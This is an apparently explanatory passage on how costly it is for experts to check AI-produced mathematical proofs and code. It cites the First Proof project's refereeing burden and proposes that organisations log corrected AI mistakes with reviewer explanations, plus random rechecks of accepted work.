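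Experts have to check each replacement, which takes a lot of work. First Proof recruited 30 referees for its 39 solutions. Abouzaid told Harvard FAS that one of the main findings was "how hard it is to check these solutions". According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), the project's third batch made the burden of reading incorrect proofs part of the evaluation. *Tricky²* (2026) points out that real AI bugs in software are also hard to collect at scale, because researchers often can't see the code or establish who wrote it.

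An organisation that uses AI agents has an advantage here, since it can see its own code and knows which parts an AI wrote. Whenever it corrects an AI mistake, it could save the flawed version, the corrected one and the reviewer's explanation. These pairs would match the work its overseers do, and collecting them would take little extra effort. They would not include mistakes that every reviewer had missed, so the organisation would also need to recheck a random sample of accepted work.
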